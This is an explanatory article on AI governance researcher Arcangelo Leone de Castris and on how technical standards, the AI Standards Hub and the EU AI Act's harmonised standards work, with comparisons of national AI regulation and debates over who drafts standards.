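# Arcangelo Leone de Castris on AI standards and international AI governance

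## Leone de Castris's work and what technical standards do

Arcangelo Leone de Castris is a researcher in AI governance at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). He writes about technical standards, the agreed documents in which experts set out requirements, methods or definitions for a product, a process or an organisation, and about how such documents support AI law. The law he has followed most closely is the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems across the European Union according to the risk of their use. With Chris Thomas, a colleague at the Turing, he has also written about what an international institution for AI safety could do. (The Italian literary scholar of the same name is a different person.)

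Leone de Castris came to AI standards from law and politics. According to a biography published by the conference organiser GRC World Forums for a November 2025 event, he holds master's degrees in law from Bocconi University, political science from the College of Europe in Bruges and social sciences from the University of Chicago, where he spent a year as a Fulbright scholar. He has worked as a parliamentary assistant at the European Parliament in Brussels and as programme director of Macao, an independent art venue in Milan.

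In 2023 he signed his blog posts as a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. By November 2025, the latest dated record of his post, he was a research manager there. An undated staff page of the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative led by the Turing, lists him with the same title in the institute's Public Policy Programme. He helps develop the Hub and leads the Turing's AI governance work for BridgeAI, a programme that helps UK businesses in high-growth sectors adopt AI. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, funds BridgeAI and delivers it with the Turing, Digital Catapult, the STFC Hartree Centre and the British Standards Institution (BSI), according to the Turing's *BridgeAI* page.

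He is also an expert in JTC 21, the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that drafts the standards for the EU AI Act. He therefore helps write the European standards he writes about, so he knows a process few outsiders see but also has a stake in its success. His descriptions of laws and procedures are easy to check against the texts, but his judgments about whether standards work well need a second opinion.

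### What a technical standard is

Thomas and Florian Ostmann, who led the Hub's work at the Turing before moving to the London School of Economics, defined standards as "a variety of rules and norms in everyday use". *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) adopts this definition, which is broad enough to include unwritten customs. Technical standards are narrower, since they are written down and approved by a recognised body. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), committees of experts draft the text and revise it until they reach consensus. This means general agreement with no sustained opposition on important points, and does not require unanimity.

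Many digital standards are shared rules that let devices, systems and software from different makers connect. *Shaping tomorrow*, the British government's digital standards strategy for 2026 to 2030, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), emphasises this use. AI standards more often deal with vocabulary, testing or how an organisation manages its systems. For the most capable models, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* expects standards to turn regulation into practical steps, give industry clear guidelines and make the results of different evaluations comparable.

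Standards differ from ethical principles and laws in how much detail they give and whether they are binding. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under an ethical principle, the company ought to make software that is safe and treats people fairly, but it can decide how to do so, and nobody can fine it for falling short. A law makes such conduct a legal duty and adds a penalty. The EU AI Act treats this kind of recruitment software as a high-risk AI system, and its requirements for such systems include risk management. A legislature passed the Act and public authorities can enforce it, but an engineer who reads it will not learn how to score a risk or how much testing is enough. A standard, which experts agree on in committee, supplies that kind of detail, but a company does not break the law merely by choosing not to follow it.

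One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which the two international bodies published in 2023. It is the first international standard for AI management systems, which are sets of policies, responsibilities and routines. If the recruitment company adopts it, management sets a policy on AI and decides who is responsible for what. Staff then work out what could go wrong with the ranking tool, for the company and for applicants, and how likely and serious each problem would be. They choose measures against the risks and record their choices. Later the company audits its own practice and corrects it.

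None of these steps sets an acceptable error rate for the software. Two companies could both conform to ISO/IEC 42001 and sell tools of very different quality, because the standard covers the organisation's practices. Buyers therefore cannot treat conformity as proof that a particular product is accurate or fair.

### How a voluntary document gains force

*Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), classes ISO/IEC 42001 as soft law because it carries no legal penalties and shapes behaviour through consensus and shared commitment. Commitment alone may not be enough to make a company that is short of time and money follow the standard. The standard becomes more binding when another document with legal or commercial weight refers to it.

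A contract is the simplest such document. A bank that buys the recruitment software can make ISO/IEC 42001 a term of the purchase, and a supplier that ignores the standard then breaches the contract. Public procurement works the same way on a larger scale. If a government department accepts bids only from companies that meet the standard, then even without a change in the law by parliament, the standard becomes compulsory in practice for anyone who wants the work.

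Buyers rarely have the means to check a supplier's routines, so they rely on certification bodies, which audit the company against the standard and issue a certificate. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) uses another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, to assess the bodies that certify management systems. Setting up accreditation and certification takes time. According to news items from BMTA, a British trade association for measurement and testing, UKAS was still developing its accreditation for AI management systems in July 2024 and granted BSI accreditation for AI certification in January 2026.

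Legislators can also attach a legal advantage to a standard. In the EU they do this through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. According to the JRC, the Commission's research centre, these standards give providers of high-risk AI systems a presumption of conformity once the Commission has assessed them and published them in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may use another method, but must then show that it satisfies the law. ISO/IEC 42001 was not written at the Commission's request, and a certificate for it does not by itself bring the presumption.

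### The AI Standards Hub

If a voluntary standard can become close to compulsory, it matters who knows about the drafting and who takes part. Most organisations that standards affect don't know about the drafting or take part in it. The British government set up the AI Standards Hub, as part of its National AI Strategy, to involve more of them. In interviews for the Hub's 2023 evaluation, people described standards development as "impenetrable" to newcomers, and one complained that standards organisations offer no introduction to a mass of "very boring documents".

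The AI Standards Hub is a partnership between the Turing, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). The Turing leads the partnership and contributes its research on AI. BSI is the national standards body and represents the UK in international standards work. NPL, the national measurement institute, contributes expertise in reliable measurement, which is difficult with AI. The Hub's "About" page also lists UKAS among the organisations behind it. These bodies have expertise, but they also have interests of their own. BSI both helps to develop AI standards and certifies companies against them, so it gains when more companies use the standards.

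Before the launch, the partners held six roundtables with groups ranging from AI start-ups to regulators and consumer organisations, and surveyed more than 300 people. The AI Standards Hub reported in its opening post that every group rated the importance of standards higher than the amount of thought it had given them so far. The partners took this as evidence of demand for the Hub, which seems reasonable, although the survey went to people already interested in the subject.

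The launch event on 12 October 2022 drew 1,024 people, 916 of them online. The Hub has worked along four lines since then:

- an observatory, whose main part is a searchable database of AI standards, both published and in development;
- community and collaboration, through workshops, live events and online forums;
- knowledge and training, including online courses on how standards bodies work and how to contribute to them;
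- research and analysis, such as surveys of the field, studies of gaps in the existing standards and policy recommendations.

A six-month pilot ran until March 2023, with about £1.3 million from DSIT and in-kind contributions from the partners. DSIT then commissioned a review from Oxford Information Labs, a consultancy. *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023) assessed five kinds of impact (awareness of standards, community building, training, international influence and domestic influence) and three aspects of how the partners ran the project. It drew on a survey of participants, 16 interviews, a questionnaire for DSIT and the partners, and the partners' own monitoring reports.

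By the end of the pilot the database held 346 standards, up from nearly 300 at launch, and users had searched it more than 6,000 times. The website had 869 registered users. A forum for regulators had grown from 21 people to 71, representing 25 regulatory bodies, after regulators told the Hub that they lacked the time to influence standards and didn't understand them well enough. Participants responded favourably in a survey that used a scale of 1 to 10, on which the evaluators counted 6 or more as positive, 5 as neutral and 4 or less as negative.

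| Subject of the question | Answers | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hub's resources met expectations | 28 | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| The Hub helps the UK AI community to influence and engage with standards | 25 | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| The Hub helps the UK to an internationally recognised voice (first result) | 24 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| The Hub helps the UK to an internationally recognised voice (second result) | 25 | 56% | 24% | 20% |

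Only 29 people, about 3% of registered users, answered the survey, so the 68% in the second row comes to 17 people. Taylor and colleagues urged caution with these figures and pointed out that users who had lost interest were less likely to reply. The scoring is also generous, since it counts a 6 the same as a 10. As the last two rows show, the evaluation prints the same statement twice with different results. One of these results probably belongs to one of two similar statements in the questionnaire, on the UK's voice in market behaviour and in policy decisions. The evaluation's summary gives only the higher figure.

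The evaluation's most positive result is that 82.4% of respondents saw the Hub as a good place to collaborate and share knowledge, but it does not say how many people answered that question. The survey had at most 29 respondents, and the only result within that limit that rounds to 82.4% is 14 out of 17, which suggests that many people skipped the question.

The evaluation is also weak on independence. DSIT paid for the pilot, ran the survey, conducted the interviews and commissioned the review, and the findings on how well the partners worked together come mostly from the partners. The pilot was too short to show any effect on standards themselves. Most interviewees accepted that they could not judge whether the Hub had led anyone to adopt a standard, and the evaluation does not count new British participants in drafting committees. The closest measure it has is 793 clicks from the Hub's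 database to the BSI site that housed draft standards. The evidence supports the claim that the Hub quickly built services its active users valued, which is more modest than Taylor and colleagues' description of the pilot as "extremely successful".

Funding was the main concern for the future. The partners said a six-month horizon had kept them from planning far ahead, and DSIT wanted them to find other funders and take over full ownership. The evaluators advised them to spend the next six months planning for the following two to three years. The Hub continued after the pilot, and UKAS's *AI Standards Hub Global Summit 2026* page announced a two-day meeting in Glasgow for 16 and 17 March 2026.

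### Main texts

Leone de Castris has published little so far, and much of it consists of description for policymakers and companies. His main texts on AI governance are these:

- 2023: Leone de Castris, in *International trends in AI governance*, surveyed nine jurisdictions and described the four that were pursuing legally enforceable rules for AI.
- 2023: Leone de Castris and Thomas, in *What role do standards play in the EU AI Act?*, examined the changes to the role of standards that the European Parliament had proposed on 14 June, and welcomed them as a step forward.
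- August 2024: Leone De Castris and Thomas (2024), in *The potential functions of an international institution for AI safety*, listed tasks that states could carry out together, drawing on international bodies in other policy areas and on the new British and American AI safety institutes.
- August 2025: Leone de Castris (2025), in *AI Governance around the world*, described the EU's AI rules and its standards system, for a series of country profiles that The Alan Turing Institute draws exclusively from primary sources.

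## How standards put the EU AI Act into practice

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, inform users, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is accurate, robust and secure. Articles 9 to 15 set out these requirements in general terms and leave the methods to technical standards, as EU law has long done for toys, machinery and medical devices.

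### From legal duty to presumption of conformity

The European Commission starts the procedure with a standardisation request, in which it lists the legal provisions that need standards and sets a delivery date. It adopted the request for the AI Act on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the final Act appeared. According to the Commission, the request covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023, updated 2025) explain that standards bodies may refuse a request but usually accept, even when they doubt they can meet the date.

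JTC 21, where Leone de Castris is one of the experts, then drafts the standards in working groups. The experts receive no pay from CEN or CENELEC, and confidentiality rules forbid them to disclose working drafts or discussions. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wants more openness, according to her office's news item *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026).

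Where an international standard fits the law, JTC 21 can adopt it instead of writing a new one. But the European Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 differ from those of the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a separate standard. The result is EN 18286, the first AI Act standard to complete every step.

When a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry. The national standards bodies collect comments in their countries, vote on the draft and send the comments back to the working group. Countries often want opposite changes, so the experts must find a compromise, reject one side's change or delete the disputed passage. If they delete it, the standard may cover less than the Commission asked for. The national bodies then hold a formal vote on the revised text. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy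 Alert, a database of digital regulation.

CEN and CENELEC publish the adopted standard and usually charge for it. That practice has been in some doubt since a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in March 2024. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards that were available only for a fee, and the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the judgment did not affect the copyright in standards, and that it is unclear whether the Commission must now publish all harmonised standards or only release them on request.

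The Commission assesses whether a published standard satisfies its request and matches the Act before citing it in the Official Journal. An annex linking each clause to a legal requirement helps with this assessment. Commission officials also attend JTC 21's meetings as observers, so they can raise problems during the drafting. The presumption of conformity for EN 18286 began only when the Commission cited the standard on 14 October, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had announced in July that it "changes everything". The presumption covers the subject of the standard, the provider's quality management system under Article 17.

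### A hiring tool with and without a standard

Article 9 requires the company in the earlier example, which sells software for ranking job applicants, to identify the tool's known and foreseeable risks, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the state of the art. One such risk is that the software has learned from past hiring decisions to give people with career breaks a low rank, which would put many women at a disadvantage.

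Suppose first that the Commission has cited a standard for risk management. Pouget and colleagues write that it could specify who has to find the remaining risk acceptable, how to estimate that risk, and when to consult the people affected, and could include a checklist of hazards that a competent practitioner should know. Following the standard, the company compares the rankings of men and women with similar qualifications, changes the model where it finds a gap, and records why it accepts the remaining risk. It then declares that the tool conforms to the Act and attaches the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. If a public authority later doubts this, it has to show that the tool falls short of Article 9.

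Without a cited standard, the company has the same duty but must devise its own method. It could borrow parts of ISO/IEC 42001, follow a handbook or ask a law firm. If the authority then asks why the company consulted no applicants, or why it thought a small remaining gap acceptable, the company has to justify each choice from the wording of the Act.

In either case, the company can sell the tool without having an outside body check it first. Among the stand-alone high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessment. Following the standard therefore helps the company avoid a dispute about its method, but there is no required audit for it to avoid. That benefit may still be large. Gornet and Maxwell regard harmonised standards as close to compulsory in practice, because hardly any manufacturer would take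 the commercial risk of not following them.

### What Leone de Castris and Thomas expected

In 2023, Leone de Castris and Thomas examined the European Parliament's amendments to the draft Act. They started from the Commission's draft request of December 2022, under which CEN and CENELEC were to produce ten deliverables by 31 January 2025. The Commission had already extended that deadline to 30 April 2025 in the request it adopted in May.

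They found through a keyword search that the Parliament's text mentioned "standards" 27 times more than the original proposal. They attributed the increase to the rapid development of AI since 2021 and to the Parliament's wish to make the drafting of standards more legitimate, partly through rules on participation. The count is a crude measure because it includes the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which create no duties of their own.

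Their argument about foundation models, the Parliament's term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, is stronger. Neither the original proposal nor the draft request addressed such models. The Parliament added a new Article 28(b), which gave their providers duties on matters such as risk, data governance, security and energy use. It also added Article 40(1a), which required the Commission's request to cover all the requirements of the law. Leone de Castris and Thomas read the two together and concluded, correctly on the draft's wording, that the standards bodies would also have to write standards for foundation models. They called the amendments "a step forward in developing effective standards" and added that the outcome depended on the remaining negotiations.

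In those negotiations, foundation models became general-purpose AI models and got their own chapter. The final Article 40 kept the wider scope, as it still provides for standardisation requests that cover these models. But the legislators also gave providers of these models a code of practice, which they can use to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission endorsed such a code in 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission had still not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

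The code has less legal force than a standard. Providers may rely on it, but it gives no presumption of conformity, as the legislators confirmed in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer. The Parliament also wanted the standards bodies to work towards six ethical principles, which the Commission would write into its request, but the final Act mentions such principles only in a recital.

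Including foundation models improved the Act's coverage, because a law on AI that ignored the most widely used models would soon have been out of date. But each new subject adds work for JTC 21, the committee that drafts the standards, which has yet to finish the original ten areas. Leone de Castris and Thomas did not discuss whether it could handle more. Standards for foundation models would probably have been delayed too, whereas the code of practice was ready before providers could be fined for breaching the duties it supports.

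Leone de Castris returned to the EU's rules in his 2025 profile, where he covers aims, definitions, public investments and standards without passing judgment.

The EU's standards also matter to companies elsewhere, because the Act applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market. A British or American maker of hiring software has the same reason as a French one to follow a European standard. European standards also draw on international ones. According to Gornet and Maxwell, almost 33% of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's from IEC. The overlap may be smaller in AI. A company that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 for customers around the world now needs to check its routines against EN 18286 if it wants the presumption of conformity in Europe.

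### Late standards and a postponed law

CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 30 April 2025. This had no automatic consequences, since a request stays in effect after its deadline. Although CEN-CENELEC had told the press in April that some of the work would run into 2026, the Commission amended the request in June and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

Part of the explanation is the size of the job. According to Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, a post on the AI Standards Hub's website, hundreds of experts from 35 countries take part in JTC 21, and they have argued over working methods as well as content. The subject is also difficult to standardise. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) note in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a standard needs methods that independent laboratories can repeat with consistent results. But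 an AI model can give different answers to the same input, and its behaviour changes when the provider updates it or when the data it receives in use begin to differ from its training data.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts and pass them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then be addressed only in the next version of the standard, so a company could be following a text with faults that the committee already knows about.

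The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to the European Parliament's timeline, EN 18286 was the only one the Commission had cited by late October, and the others were still in development. The unfinished standards include the one for risk management, so the hiring company would have to take the route without a standard if Article 9 applied today. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that a draft of the cybersecurity standard was on sale by July.

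By then the legislators had given up on the original timetable. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply. The European Union's legislators gave two main reasons for it: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise the rules. To keep the old date, they argued, would have raised the cost of compliance without good reason. As of December 2026 the main dates are these:

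| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; new bans, such as on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Transparency, such as telling users that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
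| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Our hiring company therefore has another year. It may have longer, because a system lawfully on the market before the rules apply can stay there without new duties unless its design changes significantly.

For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about how they were preparing for the standards. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that implementing a single standard takes 6 to 12 months and calls the timetable then in force unrealistic for most organisations, especially small ones. The German AI Association and the General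 Catalyst Institute, which belongs to an investment firm, backed the study, and both have an interest in more time for AI companies. The sample is also small and consists of leading firms, but the legislators came to much the same conclusion about the timetable a year later.

The new dates may be tight as well. The Commission cited EN 18286 about a year after its public enquiry began in late 2025. If the cybersecurity standard entered its enquiry in July 2026 and moves at the same speed, the Commission will cite it in the middle of 2027. Providers of Annex III systems would then have about five months to implement it, less than the shortest time in the interview study. They can prepare from the drafts, but they may have to redo some of the work. If standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, which it has not done so far.

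The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, began to enforce the rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and those with the most advanced models must also address dangers such as loss of human control. These rules apply even though there are no harmonised standards for them. By contrast, late standards delayed the high-risk rules, partly because no substitute was ready.

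### Standards and fundamental rights

Gornet and Maxwell, two researchers at Télécom Paris, raise an objection that more time will not answer. They argue that no technical standard, however well drafted, can certify that an AI system respects fundamental rights. Harmonised standards and the CE mark come from product safety, where a laboratory can test whether a material resists fire up to a given temperature. The AI Act is the first EU law to also use them for rights such as non-discrimination. But whether someone has suffered discrimination depends on the circumstances, and in the end a court decides.

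Their main example is fairness, which has many technical definitions that can conflict. COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict whether offenders will commit another crime, was fair by one measure and unfair to Black defendants by another. The same can happen with the hiring tool. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply, and 50 of the younger and 20 of the older applicants are qualified. The tool shortlists 50 younger applicants, of whom 40 are qualified, and 20 older applicants, of whom 16 are qualified. It treats the groups alike by two measures, since in each group 80% of the shortlisted applicants are qualified and 80% of the qualified applicants are shortlisted.

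Yet the tool has shortlisted half of the younger applicants and only a fifth of the older ones. It also shortlisted 20% of the unqualified younger applicants (10 out of 50), but only 5% of the unqualified older ones (4 out of 80). As long as the groups differ in their share of qualified people and the tool makes mistakes, it cannot be equal on all these measures. A committee that writes one of them into a standard is therefore making a decision about discrimination, even if it appears to be only choosing a formula.

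Gornet and Maxwell think a threshold would make matters worse because it would permit some level of discrimination. Companies could stop improving once their product was "fair enough", and the public might take the CE mark as proof that a product respects people's rights. The mark has misled people about safety before, when it appeared on defective breast implants. The Weizenbaum Institute has similarly criticised the Act for leaving too much to private standard-setting and conformity assessment. The hiring company, for example, assesses its own tool.

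The best reply is to give standards a smaller role. Bisconti and Galisai argue that without standards, every provider would have to devise its own way to prove compliance and every assessor would have to start from scratch. They propose general standards that specify the process, tests and records, with separate standards setting the thresholds for each sector. The same test of how a model handles unfamiliar data could be used in both hospitals and railways, with different pass marks. The presumption of conformity also covers only the requirements of the AI Act, so a rejected applicant can still sue under equality law.

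Gornet and Maxwell could accept much of this. They want standards to define terms, describe the available measures of fairness and set out how to run a risk assessment, so that authorities and buyers can compare products. EN 18286, which covers how a provider organises its work, is largely a standard of this kind. The disagreement is over the sector thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai's worked example is medical triage, where a standard can require a model to catch a minimum share of serious cases. A standard for hiring would have to set the largest tolerable gap between younger and older applicants, a number Gornet and Maxwell would leave to regulators and judges.

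## National approaches to AI rules and who writes the standards

Leone de Castris's 2023 survey compared the approaches of nine jurisdictions: Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, India, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. He called an approach hard if it relies on laws and regulations to set legally enforceable requirements for AI, and soft if it tends to avoid compulsory rules imposed from above. He counted Brazil, Canada, China and the EU as hard and left the soft approaches for a second post.

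### Four hard approaches and what became of them

Canada qualified through its Directive on Automated Decision-Making of April 2019, which requires federal departments that use AI in administrative decisions to follow principles such as transparency and procedural fairness. The government had also introduced the AI and Data Act, a general law that would have applied to private companies. China already had rules for companies on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", the technology behind deepfakes. In April 2023 it proposed rules for generative AI, and in May its State Council announced a general AI law.

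In 2023, the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI products get redress. Brazil had only a draft law with no timetable. Leone de Castris pointed out that the other two of the four jurisdictions had enforceable rules.

His post mentions six measures that were still pending. They have fared as follows:

| Pending in 2023 | What happened |
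|---|---|
| Canada: AI and Data Act | Died in January 2025, when the session of Parliament ended |
| China: rules for generative AI | In force since August 2023, in a milder version |
| China: general AI law | Not adopted by the end of 2025; the State Council left the draft out of its legislative plan for that year |
| EU: AI Act | In force since August 2024, with most high-risk rules now postponed to December 2027 or later |
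| EU: AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn by the Commission in 2025 for lack of any prospect of agreement |
| Brazil: AI bill | Passed the Senate in December 2024; still in the Chamber of Deputies on 1 October 2026 |

Only two of the six became law, and both changed before adoption. China's draft, for example, required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final rules require providers to take effective measures to make it more accurate.

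Brazil's AI bill has stalled in the lower house. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, made a vote depend on agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Congress then postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). By the start of October the bill had 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

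Leone de Castris surveyed South Korea but did not class its approach to AI regulation as hard. Its National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2024, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and must manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, including those used in hiring. South Korea's duties for hiring software are already in force, while the EU's equivalent duties are a year away. The Korean penalties are light, though, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine for breaching the EU's high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

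None of this makes the survey wrong about 2023, since it described what the four jurisdictions were "pursuing". But a bill is weak evidence of how a country will regulate AI, and a reader who relied on the survey's list today would wrongly expect a general AI law in Canada and none in South Korea. The post also described Canada's bill as awaiting royal approval, the last step in Canadian lawmaking, when the House of Commons had not yet passed it. It would be safer to sort countries by the rules in force, whom those rules bind and the consequences of breaking them. Canada's surviving measure, for example, binds only the federal government.

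Leone de Castris warned that his two classes "somewhat" oversimplify, because every country combines hard and soft elements and countries in the same class can differ fundamentally. The EU, for example, has a binding law that depends on voluntary standards for its detail. He still thought the classes useful for navigating international policy, and they are useful as a first sketch.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led a more detailed assessment for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, reported in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. It scores how ready 24 countries are to deal with the most capable AI systems, using 22 indicators in areas such as law, standards, evaluation and incident reporting. Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and worse on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting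 incidents and near misses. A country can therefore have binding laws but few ways to check whether anyone obeys them. Because the assessment relies on public information, it measures what governments have announced better than what they do.

Leone de Castris also argued that countries that set rules early can gain an advantage by shaping how others govern AI. His examples only partly support this. The Canadian and Brazilian bills drew on the EU's proposal, so the EU influenced other countries' drafts before it had a law. But Canada's directive came two years before that proposal, and he names no country that copied it. The size of the EU's market may explain its influence just as well as its timing does.

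### How international standards connect different laws

A company that sells hiring software in Paris and Seoul must obey the law in both places, but it may be able to use the same tests for both. An international standard can define the terms, the test method and the records to keep, while each country decides what result is good enough and how to punish a failure. A World Trade Organization agreement requires governments to base their technical regulations for products on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. The agreement covers goods, so it is less clear how far it applies to software sold as an online service.

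This works only if the standard and the law define their terms the same way. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the AI Act's quality management rules partly because the standard and the Act define risk differently. The standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which can include effects on the company's own goals, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company could therefore manage risk well under the standard and still neglect the people its software ranks.

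Three international bodies do much of the work on AI standards, and they differ in who decides:

- SC 42 is the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, and it wrote ISO/IEC 42001. National standards bodies nominate the experts who draft, and each participating country then has one vote. A standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and fails if more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it.
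- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency. Companies and universities can join its study groups and propose texts, but governments have the final say on standards with consequences for policy or regulation.
- The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association. In many of its projects people take part as individuals and not for a country. A separate group of voters must approve the result by 75%. One of its standards deals with bias in algorithms.

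Hennessy and Mügge write in *European standardization in flux* that IEEE has worked on AI standards for longer than the European bodies or ISO and IEC, and that ITU produces more standards. But ISO and IEC matter more to the EU, because agreements with CEN and CENELEC give ISO and IEC texts priority in European work. The European bodies can adopt a finished international standard, as JTC 21 did with SC 42's vocabulary of AI terms, or develop a text jointly with ISO or IEC and vote on it in parallel. In both cases, national bodies across Europe must publish the text as their own standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

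American and Chinese experts in SC 42 can therefore help write a text that becomes a European standard. The Commission has some control over the outcome. Hennessy and Mügge find that it can impose legal conditions on the European bodies, whose role EU law defines, but has to rely more on persuasion and support with bodies whose authority does not come from the EU. They write that it has intervened to an exceptional degree in AI by taking an active part in working groups, especially on fundamental rights, and warn that such intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. Outsiders cannot check some of their claims because their ten research interviews and their conversations with many officials and lobbyists were mostly off the record.

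The Commission describes its role more modestly. It says its seven observers in JTC 21, who have no vote, explain the law and do not draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials also reviewed every draft standard for the Act and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The two accounts are compatible, because an official who tells a working group that the Commission would not accept a clause has a good deal of influence over it without drafting it.

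### Who takes part in the drafting

Voting by country does not guarantee a balance of interests, since a national standards body may send an engineer from a large software company, a consultant or a trade unionist. Leone de Castris and Thomas found that most of the new language on standards in the European Parliament's 2023 amendments concerned two issues, one of which was participation. The Parliament wanted "a balanced representation of interests", so that standards would work better as instruments of EU policy. The amendments directed the Commission to consult an Advisory Forum of outside groups when drafting a standardisation request, and set out principles for everyone involved in the drafting.

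The final Act kept much of this. Under Article 40, the Commission must consult the Advisory Forum, and participants in standardisation should seek balanced representation and the effective participation of all relevant stakeholders. The article does not reserve seats or provide money. The consultation also came late, because the Forum did not exist when the Commission made its original request in May 2023. It held only its second meeting on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

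Three months before the Parliament's vote, Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, written for the British research group the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise in human rights law and the legitimacy to decide what the AI Act requires when people's rights are at stake. EU product law is supposed to leave political choices to legislators and only technical ones to standards bodies. The law on watercraft, for example, sets maximum noise levels in decibels. But the AI Act asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so someone has to decide what is appropriate when a mistake affects a person's rights.

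Civil society groups could supply some of the expertise, but most of the experts Galvagna consulted saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation. The work takes a lot of time, the process is opaque and complicated, and industry dominates the discussion. Galvagna proposed grants for more individuals and organisations, and a central hub to support them. These measures would widen the range of views but would not settle who has the authority to interpret rights. Galvagna looked to public bodies for that, suggesting that the Commission could write its own specifications or a benchmarking institute could take up questions that JTC 21 avoids. Galvagna interviewed few people, partly because the names of JTC 21's experts are generally not public, and called the research inconclusive.

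In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about that secrecy and said the Commission was letting a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes and working papers of their meetings, and to make consultants name their clients. It argued that the rules on openness in lawmaking should apply to harmonised standards because the EU's Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law.

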